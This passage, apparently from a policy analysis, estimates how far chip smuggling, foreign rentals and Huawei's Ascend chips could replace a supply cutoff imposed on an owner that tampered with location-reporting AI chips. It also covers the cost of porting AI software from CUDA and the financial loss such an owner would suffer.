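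Smuggled chips are unusually easy to sell in China because reselling them there is legal. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports on shipments to Russia as well as China. But nobody has published an estimate of smuggling to any other country comparable to Epoch AI's for China.

Governed chips might be harder to smuggle, because a chip that reports its location would reveal that it had moved. A buyer that had already learned to tamper with its own chips could try to tamper with the smuggled ones too. The location reports would still help suppliers find out which reseller had lost the chips and stop selling to it.

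### Renting chips abroad

Until BIS announced a rule against it in November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy, using them over the internet while a foreign company owned them. They could not simply own such chips through a foreign subsidiary, because suppliers have needed a licence since November 2023 to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS reiterated this requirement in guidance that Quartz (2026) describes.

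In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through a company named Aolani Cloud, in a cluster that Tom's Hardware values at around $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the rate ChinaTalk uses for the B200, the two deals together come to almost 130,000 H100-equivalents.

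ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known and reported projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and allows for undiscovered ones. Renting is both the largest and the most uncertain source of Chinese computing power in its count.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from about 670,000 to about nine million H100-equivalents. The lower limit counts only the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. The upper limit is the number that Chinese customers could conceivably rent. It starts with the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and excludes those that belong to companies without a cloud business, those sold to China and those that American AI developers use. King thinks the true figure is probably near the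 lower limit. No cloud provider publishes its share of Chinese customers, and BIS did not quantify the computing power involved when it announced its rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Malaysia has enough chips to make the higher estimates possible. By October 2026, one campus there held about 584,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. A large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Nobody outside the Malaysian campus seems to know who owns its chips, so its size doesn't prove that Chinese companies use them.

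Chinese companies seem able to use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. TechSpot reports that Chinese training has steadily moved to such sites since Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, in April 2025. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can be used this way because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres. That delay seems unlikely to prevent large runs, because the chips in a training run mostly communicate with one another, which they can do quickly if they are in the same building.

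Renting would be less reliable for a violator than having a domestic factory. The foreign owner of the chips needs new deliveries too, so suppliers could threaten to cut it off unless it dropped the violator. The owner can also switch off access at once, whereas chips in the violator's own building keep running. Renting would suit a violator best if it signed long contracts before it tampered. Much of the Southeast Asian capacity for Chinese customers is on contracts of five to seven years, which would work like a foreign stockpile for as long as the owners honoured them.

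### How much of the lost supply each route could replace

ChinaTalk estimates China's total computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic chips supply 32% of it, rented chips 36%, and legal and smuggled imports 16% each. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing Chinese AI companies need, also gave about 2.8 million, though its writer warns that both methods could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

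On these figures, only about a sixth of China's computing power came from legal imports, but a cutoff could reduce a Chinese owner's supply of new chips by more than a sixth. Much of the domestic share comes from chips that contain TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, and the rented chips are in countries that buy from the same suppliers.

If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, the owner of the million-chip data centre needs another 1.6 million H100-equivalents to keep its share. The table compares that need with what each route supplies to the whole of China. No single owner would get all of that supply, so the last column assumes this one gets a quarter, which is a guess.

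| Route | H100-equivalents | Share of the need if the owner gets all of it | Share if it gets a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output, from all memory | 880,000 | 55% | 14% |
| Huawei's 2026 output, from Chinese memory only | 500,000 | 31% | 8% |
| Smuggling at the 2025 rate | 480,000 | 30% | 8% |
| Renting, at ChinaTalk's estimate of the total | 1,030,000 | 64% | 16% |

If the owner got a quarter of the chips from each source, and Huawei's chips used only Chinese memory, it would replace a little under a third of what it needs in the first year. Without renting, it would replace about 15%. These estimates have wide ranges. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling in 2025 run from 189,000 to almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so a quarter of the smuggled chips could meet anywhere from 3% to 20% of the need.

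The share of lost supply that the owner could replace would probably shrink over time. In the second year the owner would need about 4.2 million more H100-equivalents to keep up. All the chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2028 would cover less than a quarter of that, even if no other Chinese company got any of them. Smugglers would have to sell almost three times as many H100-equivalents each year to keep supplying the same share, though part of that increase would come from newer chips being faster.

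In the earlier invented example of deterrence, the owner would have bought chips worth 30 a year and could replace 4. If it could replace a third, or 10, its loss over five years would fall from about 100 to 76, and the threat would outweigh a gain from tampering of at most 30, down from 40. So the premise that a violator can't replace its supply is mostly true even for China in late 2026, as long as the owner wants to keep pace with the rest of the world. An owner with more modest aims could do a lot with an extra half a million H100-equivalents.

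The United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia would have a harder time than China. Neither could count on buying from Huawei, because Chinese memory makers can't yet meet demand from Chinese chip designers. Both could try to rent or smuggle chips, but the estimates above are for a Chinese market with dozens of vendors and years of practice at evading export controls. A Gulf state would have to build a similar network after the cutoff had begun, while suppliers were watching for it.

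## What it costs to move AI work from Nvidia's CUDA to other chips

A violator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would also have to move its software. Most AI code for Nvidia chips depends on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for its own hardware. The harder it is to leave CUDA, the less a replacement chip is worth to the violator and the more a cutoff harms it.

Moving AI work from CUDA to other chips is slow and awkward, but it costs little compared with the value of a large stock of chips. Chinese companies now routinely run finished models on Huawei's Ascend processors. Training models on them is harder, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, failed at it in 2025. Programs moved to Ascend also still run slower than the Nvidia originals.

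### The layers between a model and a chip

A developer usually writes a model in a framework, most often PyTorch, as a series of operations such as multiplying two matrices. Below the framework, a compiler merges and reorders those operations so they run faster. Each operation then runs as a kernel, a small program that engineers have tuned for one kind of chip. If the model is too big for one chip, a communication library moves data between several chips.

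| Layer | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with Huawei's adapter, or Huawei's MindSpore |
| Compiler | torch.compile | ACL Graph, partly experimental |
| Library of kernels | cuDNN | aclNN |
| Language for new kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Nvidia's | Huawei's |

A trained model is a file of numbers, so it carries over to another chip unchanged. Most of the code that developers write in PyTorch also carries over, but everything below PyTorch changes. Huawei calls its version of those lower layers CANN.

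Huawei's adapter lets PyTorch call CANN's kernels. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes a Huawei system of 384 linked chips, presents this as seamless. *MindVL* (2025), which covers training a model on Ascend, warns that simply adapting CUDA-based frameworks is expensive and makes them slower.

Small jobs can be easy to move. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes moving a training method to eight Ascend 910B chips to check that it worked outside Nvidia's hardware. The researchers turned off torch.compile, which the chips didn't support, and made a few other changes. The trained seven-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as the one they started from.

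### Why kernels have to be rewritten

A chip has a little fast memory close to its arithmetic units and a lot of slower memory farther away. A good kernel cuts the data into tiles that fit the fast memory and fetches each tile just before the chip needs it. The best tile size and timing depend on the chip, so tuning a kernel for an H100 doesn't tune it for an Ascend.

Huawei's Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, give a formula for how fast a kernel could possibly run on the Ascend 910B2. The chip has six kinds of unit that work at the same time. One multiplies matrices, one handles simpler arithmetic, and the other four move data. If *t*ₖ(*δ*) is the time that unit *k* needs under a particular design *δ*, meaning a choice of tile size, schedule and so on, the limit is

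*T* = min over *δ* of [ max over *k* of *t*ₖ(*δ*) ]

A kernel can't finish before its busiest unit does, so the engineer looks for the design that minimizes that unit's time. Suppose an operation needs 6 microseconds of data movement, 4 of matrix multiplication and 2 of other arithmetic. A kernel that overlaps all three perfectly takes 6 microseconds, and one that does them one after another takes 12.

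Gao and colleagues found that data movement limits speed in 63% of the 1,060 test cases they analysed. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they are a poor guide to how fast many Ascend kernels can run.

### Moving a service that runs a finished model

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes moving two services to a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used a DeepSeek model to grade other models' answers for safety, and the other answered questions about images.

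At first, neither service would start. Yu had to write 12 patches for the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Some faults appeared only after an apparently normal start, when the first real request arrived.

Other faults produced wrong numbers. The image model was too big for eight chips, so Yu split it between two groups of eight. The software merged several separate streams of data as it passed them from one group to the other, which corrupted the model's output without any error message. Yu recommends looking for such errors by comparing results, layer by layer, with a version known to work, such as the CUDA one. Yu also had to turn off two features that speed up the service, because they conflicted with how the model handled images.

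Under sustained load, some kernels tried to read memory that didn't exist and crashed the service. Yu set up a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when necessary. The grading service worked best with about four streams of requests at once. With six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of the speed.

Both services eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well on standard tests as the original. Yu concludes that engineering effort, rather than hardware, makes up most of the cost of using these chips. Yu chose models that are unusually hard to run and tested one machine with one version of the software. Simpler models would cause less trouble, and Huawei has probably fixed some of the faults since.

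Large companies have done much better. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend systems was ready to run it, according to the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to tune V4. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek now wants to use Ascend chips for training too.

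DeepInfer, the software behind DeepSeek's own services, runs on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek released it on 20 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). It already serves large numbers of users on Huawei's Ascend 950s, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. By DeepSeek's figures, each card brings in about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices.

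### Training on a few chips

Training is harder to move, because a fault can ruin weeks of work and the chips have to exchange data constantly. In *TrainBridge*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much speed training programs lose in the move. They took 27 winning programs from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, and moved them to eight Ascend 910Cs. The table shows the times for one of these programs.

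| Set-up | Training time |
|---|---|
| Eight H100s, with the compiler | 128 seconds |
| Eight H100s, without the compiler | 338 seconds |
| Eight 910Cs, first working version | 563 seconds |
| Eight 910Cs, after tuning by an AI agent | 257 seconds |

The first working version took 4.4 times as long as the Nvidia original. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's peak speed, which accounts for a factor of 1.3. Going without a compiler accounts for another factor of 2.6, since Huawei's couldn't produce a working version of the program. Together these explain a 3.5-fold slowdown, and less efficient kernels and other overheads probably explain most of the rest.

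One operation in the original code shifted some of the model's data by one word, copying overlapping pieces of memory one after another. The compiler removed the extra copies on Nvidia's chips, but they remained on the 910C until the agent rewrote the operation, which then ran five times as fast.

Across the 27 programs, the first versions took 4.0 times as long to run as the originals on average, and tuning cut this to 2.0. For four other training jobs, tuning cut it from 2.8 to 1.5. After tuning, a 910C therefore did between half and two-thirds of the work of an H100, compared with the 76% that its peak speed would suggest. The owner still lost between an eighth and a third of the chip's expected performance because of software.

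### Training at scale

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia after it released R1 in January. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run and delayed the model. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists the suspected causes as unstable chips, slow connections between them and weaker software. The engineers had more success running models on the chips than training them.

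The connections between Huawei's chips are a weakness. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's NVLink, which joins chips within a system, is more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has since developed its own faster link, the Unified Bus.

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research centre, had better results in 2026 with post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a huge body of text. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on linked 910Cs. With the standard open-source set-up, the model used only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and communication took up more than half of their working time. The kernels for the model's unusual attention mechanism also spent most of their time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle.

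The institute's engineers raised utilisation to 34.22% by reorganising how the model was split across chips, improving the coordination with ordinary processors and rewriting the slowest kernels, partly with an AI agent. Without this work, an owner would have needed almost three times as many chips to finish in the same time. For scale, James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that the Shenzhen government announced a similar project that used 1,000 chips.

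Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, took longer to move. In June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that none of China's top models were yet known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips. That November, China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) described Xing4, a model the company pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Xing4's developers avoided some of the usual porting problems by designing the model around the chip from the start. The cluster amounts to roughly 6,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the million-chip data centre.

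DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Ascend comes at least 15 months after its R2 failure. Huawei helped DeepSeek throughout, so a delay of about a year seems a fair guess for a violator moving large-scale training from scratch. Because rivals' computing power more than doubles each year, that delay would probably matter more than the engineers' salaries.

### AMD and Google

If only Nvidia refused to sell, a violator could move to AMD's or Google's chips, but a thorough cutoff would cover those too.

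ROCm is AMD's equivalent of CUDA. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V4 ran badly on ROCm in the first days after its release, and AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by the 26th day. A customer in good standing would have lost less than a month waiting for these improvements, but a violator couldn't count on AMD's help.

Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips, which shows that a company can train leading models without CUDA. But Google designed the chips and the software together over about a decade, so its experience is a poor guide to what a sudden move would cost.

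### What AI agents have done to the cost

AI coding agents have made it much cheaper to port ordinary software. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in 11 days. One engineer supervised the AI model that converted the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code.

Kernels are harder for agents to port than a program like Bun, where an agent can check its work against good tests and is finished when they pass. A kernel can pass every test and still be too slow to use, and the agent may not be able to tell how much faster it could be. Models also have much less public code to learn from for Ascend than for CUDA.

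Agents now do well at the first half of the task, writing kernels that give the right answers. *AscendCraft* (2026) had a model write each kernel in a simplified language and then translate it into Ascend C, and 90.4% of 52 kernels came out correct. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, got 13.0% correct when it wrote Ascend C directly. Gao and colleagues cite another system that raised correctness from 11% to 83% by letting models reuse lessons from earlier attempts.

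Making kernels fast has proved harder. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 17 working Ascend kernels and up to 80 attempts to speed up each one. About 70% of the combinations of model and coding tool averaged a speedup of less than 1.2 times. GPT-5.6 averaged 1.69 times with one tool but only 1.05 times with another. At its best, Claude Opus 5 more than doubled the speed of seven of the 17 kernels.

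These results probably understate what agents can do for a violator. Engineers had already worked on the kernels, which came from Huawei's own libraries and the Ascend version of vLLM, and stronger models have come out since. A newly moved program has much more waste to remove, which is why Chen and colleagues' agent could halve training times in at most 18 hours per program.

That agent used the Nvidia version of each program as a guide. It compared the code before and after compilation, worked out what the compiler had improved, and made similar changes on the 910C. In a 12-hour test on one program, it reached 283 seconds on average, while an agent without this guide reached 419. A violator that still had its Nvidia chips could use the same method.

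### When the cost arrives

After a cutoff, the owner of the million-chip data centre could keep running its CUDA programs on its H100s, and would need CANN only for the Huawei chips it added. If it got a quarter of the AI chips Huawei can make with Chinese memory in 2026, they would provide about a ninth of its computing power after a year. It could use the Huawei chips to run finished models and keep the H100s for training.

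The owner would also pay much of the cost only once. If it employed 500 engineers for a year at $400,000 each, the $200 million bill would be about 1% of the $21 billion a year that its stock of chips could have earned in rent at March 2026 prices. Some of the work recurs, since Yu found that each new software version needed fresh patches and tests, but even a permanent team of that size would be cheap for such an owner.

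DeepSeek has already done part of the work of moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its kernel libraries (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). Anyone with Ascend chips can use them, including a company that had never planned to leave Nvidia.

Programs moved from CUDA to Huawei's chips permanently lose some speed, but smuggled and rented Nvidia chips still run CUDA. By the earlier estimates, a Chinese owner could replace about 31% of the chips it needed in the first year, roughly half of them through rentals. If slower software reduced the value of the Huawei chips by a third, that figure would fall to about 29%. Leaving CUDA therefore adds little to the penalty for a Chinese owner with access to all three sources. It would add more if suppliers stopped the smuggling and rentals, because the owner would then depend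 on Huawei alone.

### Drivers, updates and repairs

A cutoff could also end Nvidia's support for the chips a violator already has. The violator's installed drivers would keep working, but new models often need new kernels and fixes. SemiAnalysis, for example, thanked Nvidia's engineers for helping to merge a patch during its tests of DeepSeek V4. Without Nvidia's help, the violator would have to write its own patches or take them from open-source projects, which it would be hard to stop it from using.

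An owner that had tampered with its chips might not want Nvidia's updates anyway. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that chipmakers could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements through drivers or software updates. An update could then restore the safeguards the owner had disabled. The owner's safest course would be to freeze its software and give up later improvements. Over several years the loss could become noticeable, though nobody seems to have measured it.

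Losing Nvidia's repairs and spare parts as well would make the number of working chips fall a little faster.

### The H20 dispute

The threat of a cutoff might drive buyers away before any tampering occurs. In July 2025, weeks after the US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. CSIS reports that the regulators cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they had any backdoors.

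Governed chips would openly have some of the features the regulators complained about, whether or not the H20 has them. A buyer might reasonably conclude that a supplier able to check where its chips are could one day do more. CSIS compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American plan to build encryption into consumer devices with keys that the government could use. Foreign firms responded by advertising products without the chip. CSIS also mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control of its software.

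This objection is serious, but a buyer can leave only if another supplier exists. CSIS expects chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit. To match Nvidia, they would probably need the same factories and memory makers it uses, so for now only buyers in China could plausibly leave the whole supply chain. Chinese regulators were already pushing DeepSeek towards Huawei's chips in 2025, before anyone had sold a governed chip.

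### Whether selling chips keeps buyers dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that refusing to sell to China has the same effect as frightening buyers away. Huang estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero. Bernstein analysts put it at 66% in 2024. Huang said that American policy had "already largely backfired". On this view, each sale Nvidia loses means fewer developers writing for CUDA and helps Huawei improve CANN.

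Good evidence supports part of this argument. Shan and Patel describe Huawei and DeepSeek's partnership as an exchange, in which Huawei has chips but no leading AI developer and DeepSeek has models but can't buy enough computing power. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have had much less reason to assign engineers to Huawei's software.

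But Chinese policy has also reduced Nvidia's sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing has told domestic companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad and is pressing for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of domestic demand. CSIS says Beijing used earlier American controls to justify investing in its own chipmakers and would do the same with tracking requirements. More American sales might therefore slow the move to Huawei without stopping it.

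The argument also treats CUDA as the main source of dependence. The migration cases suggest that software can keep a buyer dependent on Nvidia for a year or so, and for less time as agents improve and more kernels become public. The shortage of good chips and memory will keep a Chinese buyer dependent for longer, and selling more chips would do little to prolong that shortage.

### Buyers that prepare in advance

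Some Chinese developers now support several kinds of chip from the start. Tom's Hardware reported that when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in 2025, the Chinese chip suppliers Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon quickly adapted their software to run it. Chu writes that a recent model from the Chinese company SenseTime had support from more than ten Chinese chipmakers on its release day.

Such a developer does most of the work of leaving CUDA while it can still buy Nvidia chips. It can fix faults without a deadline, compare results on both kinds of hardware, and keep its best training programs on Nvidia until the alternative is good enough. If it later considers tampering, it will already have done most of the switching work that a supply cutoff would require.

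## How large the loss is for three kinds of violator

An owner whose computing power matched a rival's when its chip supply was cut off would have about a third as much as the rival a year later and about 4% as much after three years. Most of its chips would still work, though, and better algorithms would let them do far more of any given task than at the cutoff. The size of the loss also depends on whether the owner borrowed to buy its chips and whether its country can make more.

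### Two owners with equal stocks

Suppose a violator and a rival each hold a million H100-equivalents on the day suppliers stop selling to the violator. From then on the violator buys nothing and loses 10% of its chips a year to breakdowns, while the rival's stock triples every year. Let *f* be the share of its chips that the violator loses each year and *g* the factor by which the rival's stock grows. After *t* years, the violator's stock as a fraction of the rival's is

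((1 − *f*) / *g*)^*t*

With *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 3, the part in brackets is 0.3. The violator has 30% of the rival's computing power after one year, 9% after two and 2.7% after three. These percentages don't depend on the size of the stocks as long as they start equal, so they would also apply to two firms with 50,000 chips each.

| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stocks | 1 million H100-equivalents each | Assumed |
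| Violator's breakdowns | 10% a year | Assumed, close to the 9% extrapolated from Meta's training record |
| Violator's new chips | None | Assumed |
| Growth of the rival's stock, base case | 3-fold a year | Measured for the world in 2025, assumed for this rival and for later years |
| Growth of the rival's stock, rerun | 2.6-fold a year | Measured for the world over the latest year, assumed for this rival and for later years |
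| Fall in the computation a task needs | 3-fold a year | Assumed, close to an older estimate of 2.8-fold |

Even the measured inputs are estimates that Epoch AI derives from chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and press reports. In most of its 90% ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

Growth has slowed a little since 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power buyers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock ends up growing at that rate too, so the 2.5-fold figure is consistent with the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity. Epoch AI estimates a higher average since 2022, at 3.3-fold a year.

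| Growth of the rival's stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold a year, the world's latest rate | 35% | 12% | 4.1% |
| 3-fold a year, the base case | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 3.3-fold a year, the world's average since 2022 | 27% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| 4-fold a year, OpenAI's rate in 2024 and 2025 | 23% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

The rival's chips break down too, but the world totals still include the broken ones. If the rival also lost 10% of its chips a year, the violator would have 4.7% of the rival's computing power after three years at the latest growth rate, instead of 4.1%. The gap is much wider if the two owners compete to run AI agents, because the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. The violator would have 20% of the rival's capacity after one year and less than 1% after three.

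These year-end figures overstate the early loss, because the rival's new chips arrive over the course of the year. If both stocks change smoothly at the latest rates, the violator does 57% as much computation as the rival during the first year, 20% as much during the second and 7% during the third. Installation delays reduce the early loss further, because a violator with uninstalled chips could keep expanding for some months after its last delivery. Epoch AI estimates that only about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

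### What the remaining chips can still do

After three years, the violator has 729,000 working chips, or 73% of what it started with. If better algorithms cut the computation a task needs by two-thirds each year, each chip can then do 27 times as much of that task. The remaining chips can do almost 20 times as much as the full stock could on the day of the cutoff.

That figure depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The older estimate behind the threefold assumption puts the doubling time for efficiency at five to 14 months. If efficiency doubles every 14 months, the remaining chips do about four times as much as the full stock did, and if it doubles every five months, they do more than 100 times as much. The violator's capacity for a fixed task would grow even if progress were far slower, since an improvement of 11% a year is enough to make up for the breakdowns.

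Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If each H100 achieves a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a million of them could repeat the run in about 18 days. After three years of breakdowns, the remaining chips would take 24 days, or less than one day with the assumed gain from algorithms. These figures assume that the whole stock can work on one run, which is hard in practice, but the violator could still repeat the run at several times lower efficiency.

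None of this helps the violator catch up with its rival. In the base case, the rival has 27 times as many chips as it started with, and with the same algorithms it can do 729 times as much of the task as before.

### Who holds the world's AI chips

The equal start is unusual because few owners have a million H100-equivalents. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the "hyperscalers", the five American companies that operate the largest data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. According to Epoch AI, their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the total.

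Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to ask how many chips could be hidden from inspectors. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million total to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. The table combines figures from both sources.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
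|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 | 4% |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Seven American companies held about 78% of the total, and American courts and regulators already have power over them. The case for a cutoff is stronger for the owners of the remaining 22%.

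The Chinese share is too low, because the last row probably includes smuggled chips. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 would raise it to about 9%. This agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's calculation from customs records that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72% in the United States. All other countries together would then have about 18%. That share of the total at the end of 2025 is 3.6 million H100-equivalents, so an importing state with a million of them would have held more than a quarter of the computing power outside the United States and China.

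OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that both companies own very little of this hardware. They rent the rest from cloud companies. A developer that tampered with rented chips could lose all of them as soon as the cloud company found out, which is a far heavier penalty than losing future supply.

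### A cloud firm that depends on new chips and debt

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and its chip stock is close to the million used in the calculation. Nobody has accused it of tampering, and it is the example here because it publishes unusually detailed figures. It had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 and about half a million three years later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

CoreWeave buys all of its GPUs from Nvidia because its contracts with customers require them. When demand exceeds supply, it depends on how Nvidia allocates chips. Early access to new chips is also part of what CoreWeave sells. Its *2025 Annual Report* says the company is "consistently the first to bring next-generation hardware to market". Nvidia is both an investor in CoreWeave and one of its customers, as Fortune (2025) reported when CoreWeave was preparing to go public.

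The hyperscalers also depend on Nvidia, though they have more bargaining power as buyers. Together they provide slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and Microsoft alone provides about a fifth. Google is the exception, since about three quarters of its computing power comes from its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Its TPUs would protect it if Nvidia alone cut off supply, but not against a wider cutoff.

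CoreWeave would immediately lose the growth it has already arranged to pay for. In early 2026, it reported more than 850 megawatts of active power and contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts. If suppliers had cut it off then, nearly three quarters of the contracted power would have had no chips to run. CoreWeave planned to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, six or seven times its 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion, so it had to raise most of the money from outside the business.

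The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors are worried about how much neoclouds are borrowing. A cutoff could turn that debt into a crisis. Suppose a cloud firm borrows $25 billion to buy a million H100s at $25,000 each, Epoch AI's price for the chip, and repays the loan over five years at 10% interest. It would owe $6.6 billion a year in repayments and spend about $1.2 billion a year on electricity. If it rents out 80% of its chips at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, it takes in $16.5 billion a year at first. The loan terms and the 80% are assumptions, and the chip and rental prices are market prices.

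If the rental price holds, the firm still earns $12 billion a year after three years of breakdowns and easily repays the loan. If the price instead falls by a third each year, as fast as the same computing power gets cheaper to buy new, then after about a year and a half the firm's income no longer covers its payments. A firm that had also borrowed for servers and buildings would run short sooner.

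Falling prices would also hurt a firm in good standing, but that firm could install newer chips and borrow against the income from them, which the cut-off firm cannot do. Its lenders may also hold its chips as security, an arrangement that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* mentions, and altered chips from a known violator would presumably be hard to resell.

CoreWeave could lose its customers before it runs out of money. Microsoft accounted for 62% of its revenue in 2024, and one other company for 15%. Microsoft also buys more from Nvidia than anyone else, so it would have a strong reason to avoid a cloud provider that Nvidia had stopped supplying.

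The cloud firm has the most to lose of the three violators. It could go bankrupt within two years even if most of its chips still work.

### A state that imports all its chips

A state can keep its data centres open without making a profit, so the penalty would mainly make it fall behind its rival. If the two started level, the state would have 35% of the rival's computing power after one year and 4.1% after three, as in the table above.

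But most importing states would not have kept pace even without a cutoff. To match growth of 2.6-fold a year while replacing broken chips, a state with a million H100-equivalents would have to buy 1.7 million in the first year, 4.4 million in the second and 11.5 million in the third. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s and costs $40,000, the first year's purchases would cost about $27 billion. If the cost of computing power keeps falling by a third a year, all three years' purchases would cost roughly $160 billion, excluding buildings and power stations.

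Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates might consider spending that much. A state with a smaller budget loses less from a cutoff because it would have bought fewer chips. After three years, a richer state that doubled its stock annually would have had 46% of the rival's computing power, and a poorer one that expanded by half annually would have had 19%. The cutoff leaves either state with 4%, so the richer one loses about 41 percentage points and the poorer one about 15.

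Maintaining its current stock of chips, by contrast, would be cheap for the state. It would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace broken chips, which would cost $1.6 billion at the same Blackwell price, or perhaps twice that from smugglers. Smugglers brought almost five times that number into China in 2025. The state would still fall to 5.7% of the rival's computing power after three years, but it would keep its million chips for as long as it could find replacements.

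The "state" category also includes some cloud firms. Nvidia uses the label "sovereign AI" for data centres meant to make a country less dependent on others, and these made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI notes that governments promote these projects but companies usually own them, and that many of the owners are neoclouds outside the United States. If one of these companies tampered on its government's behalf, it would face the same pressure from lenders as any other cloud firm, unless the government took over its debts.

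### A state with its own chip industry

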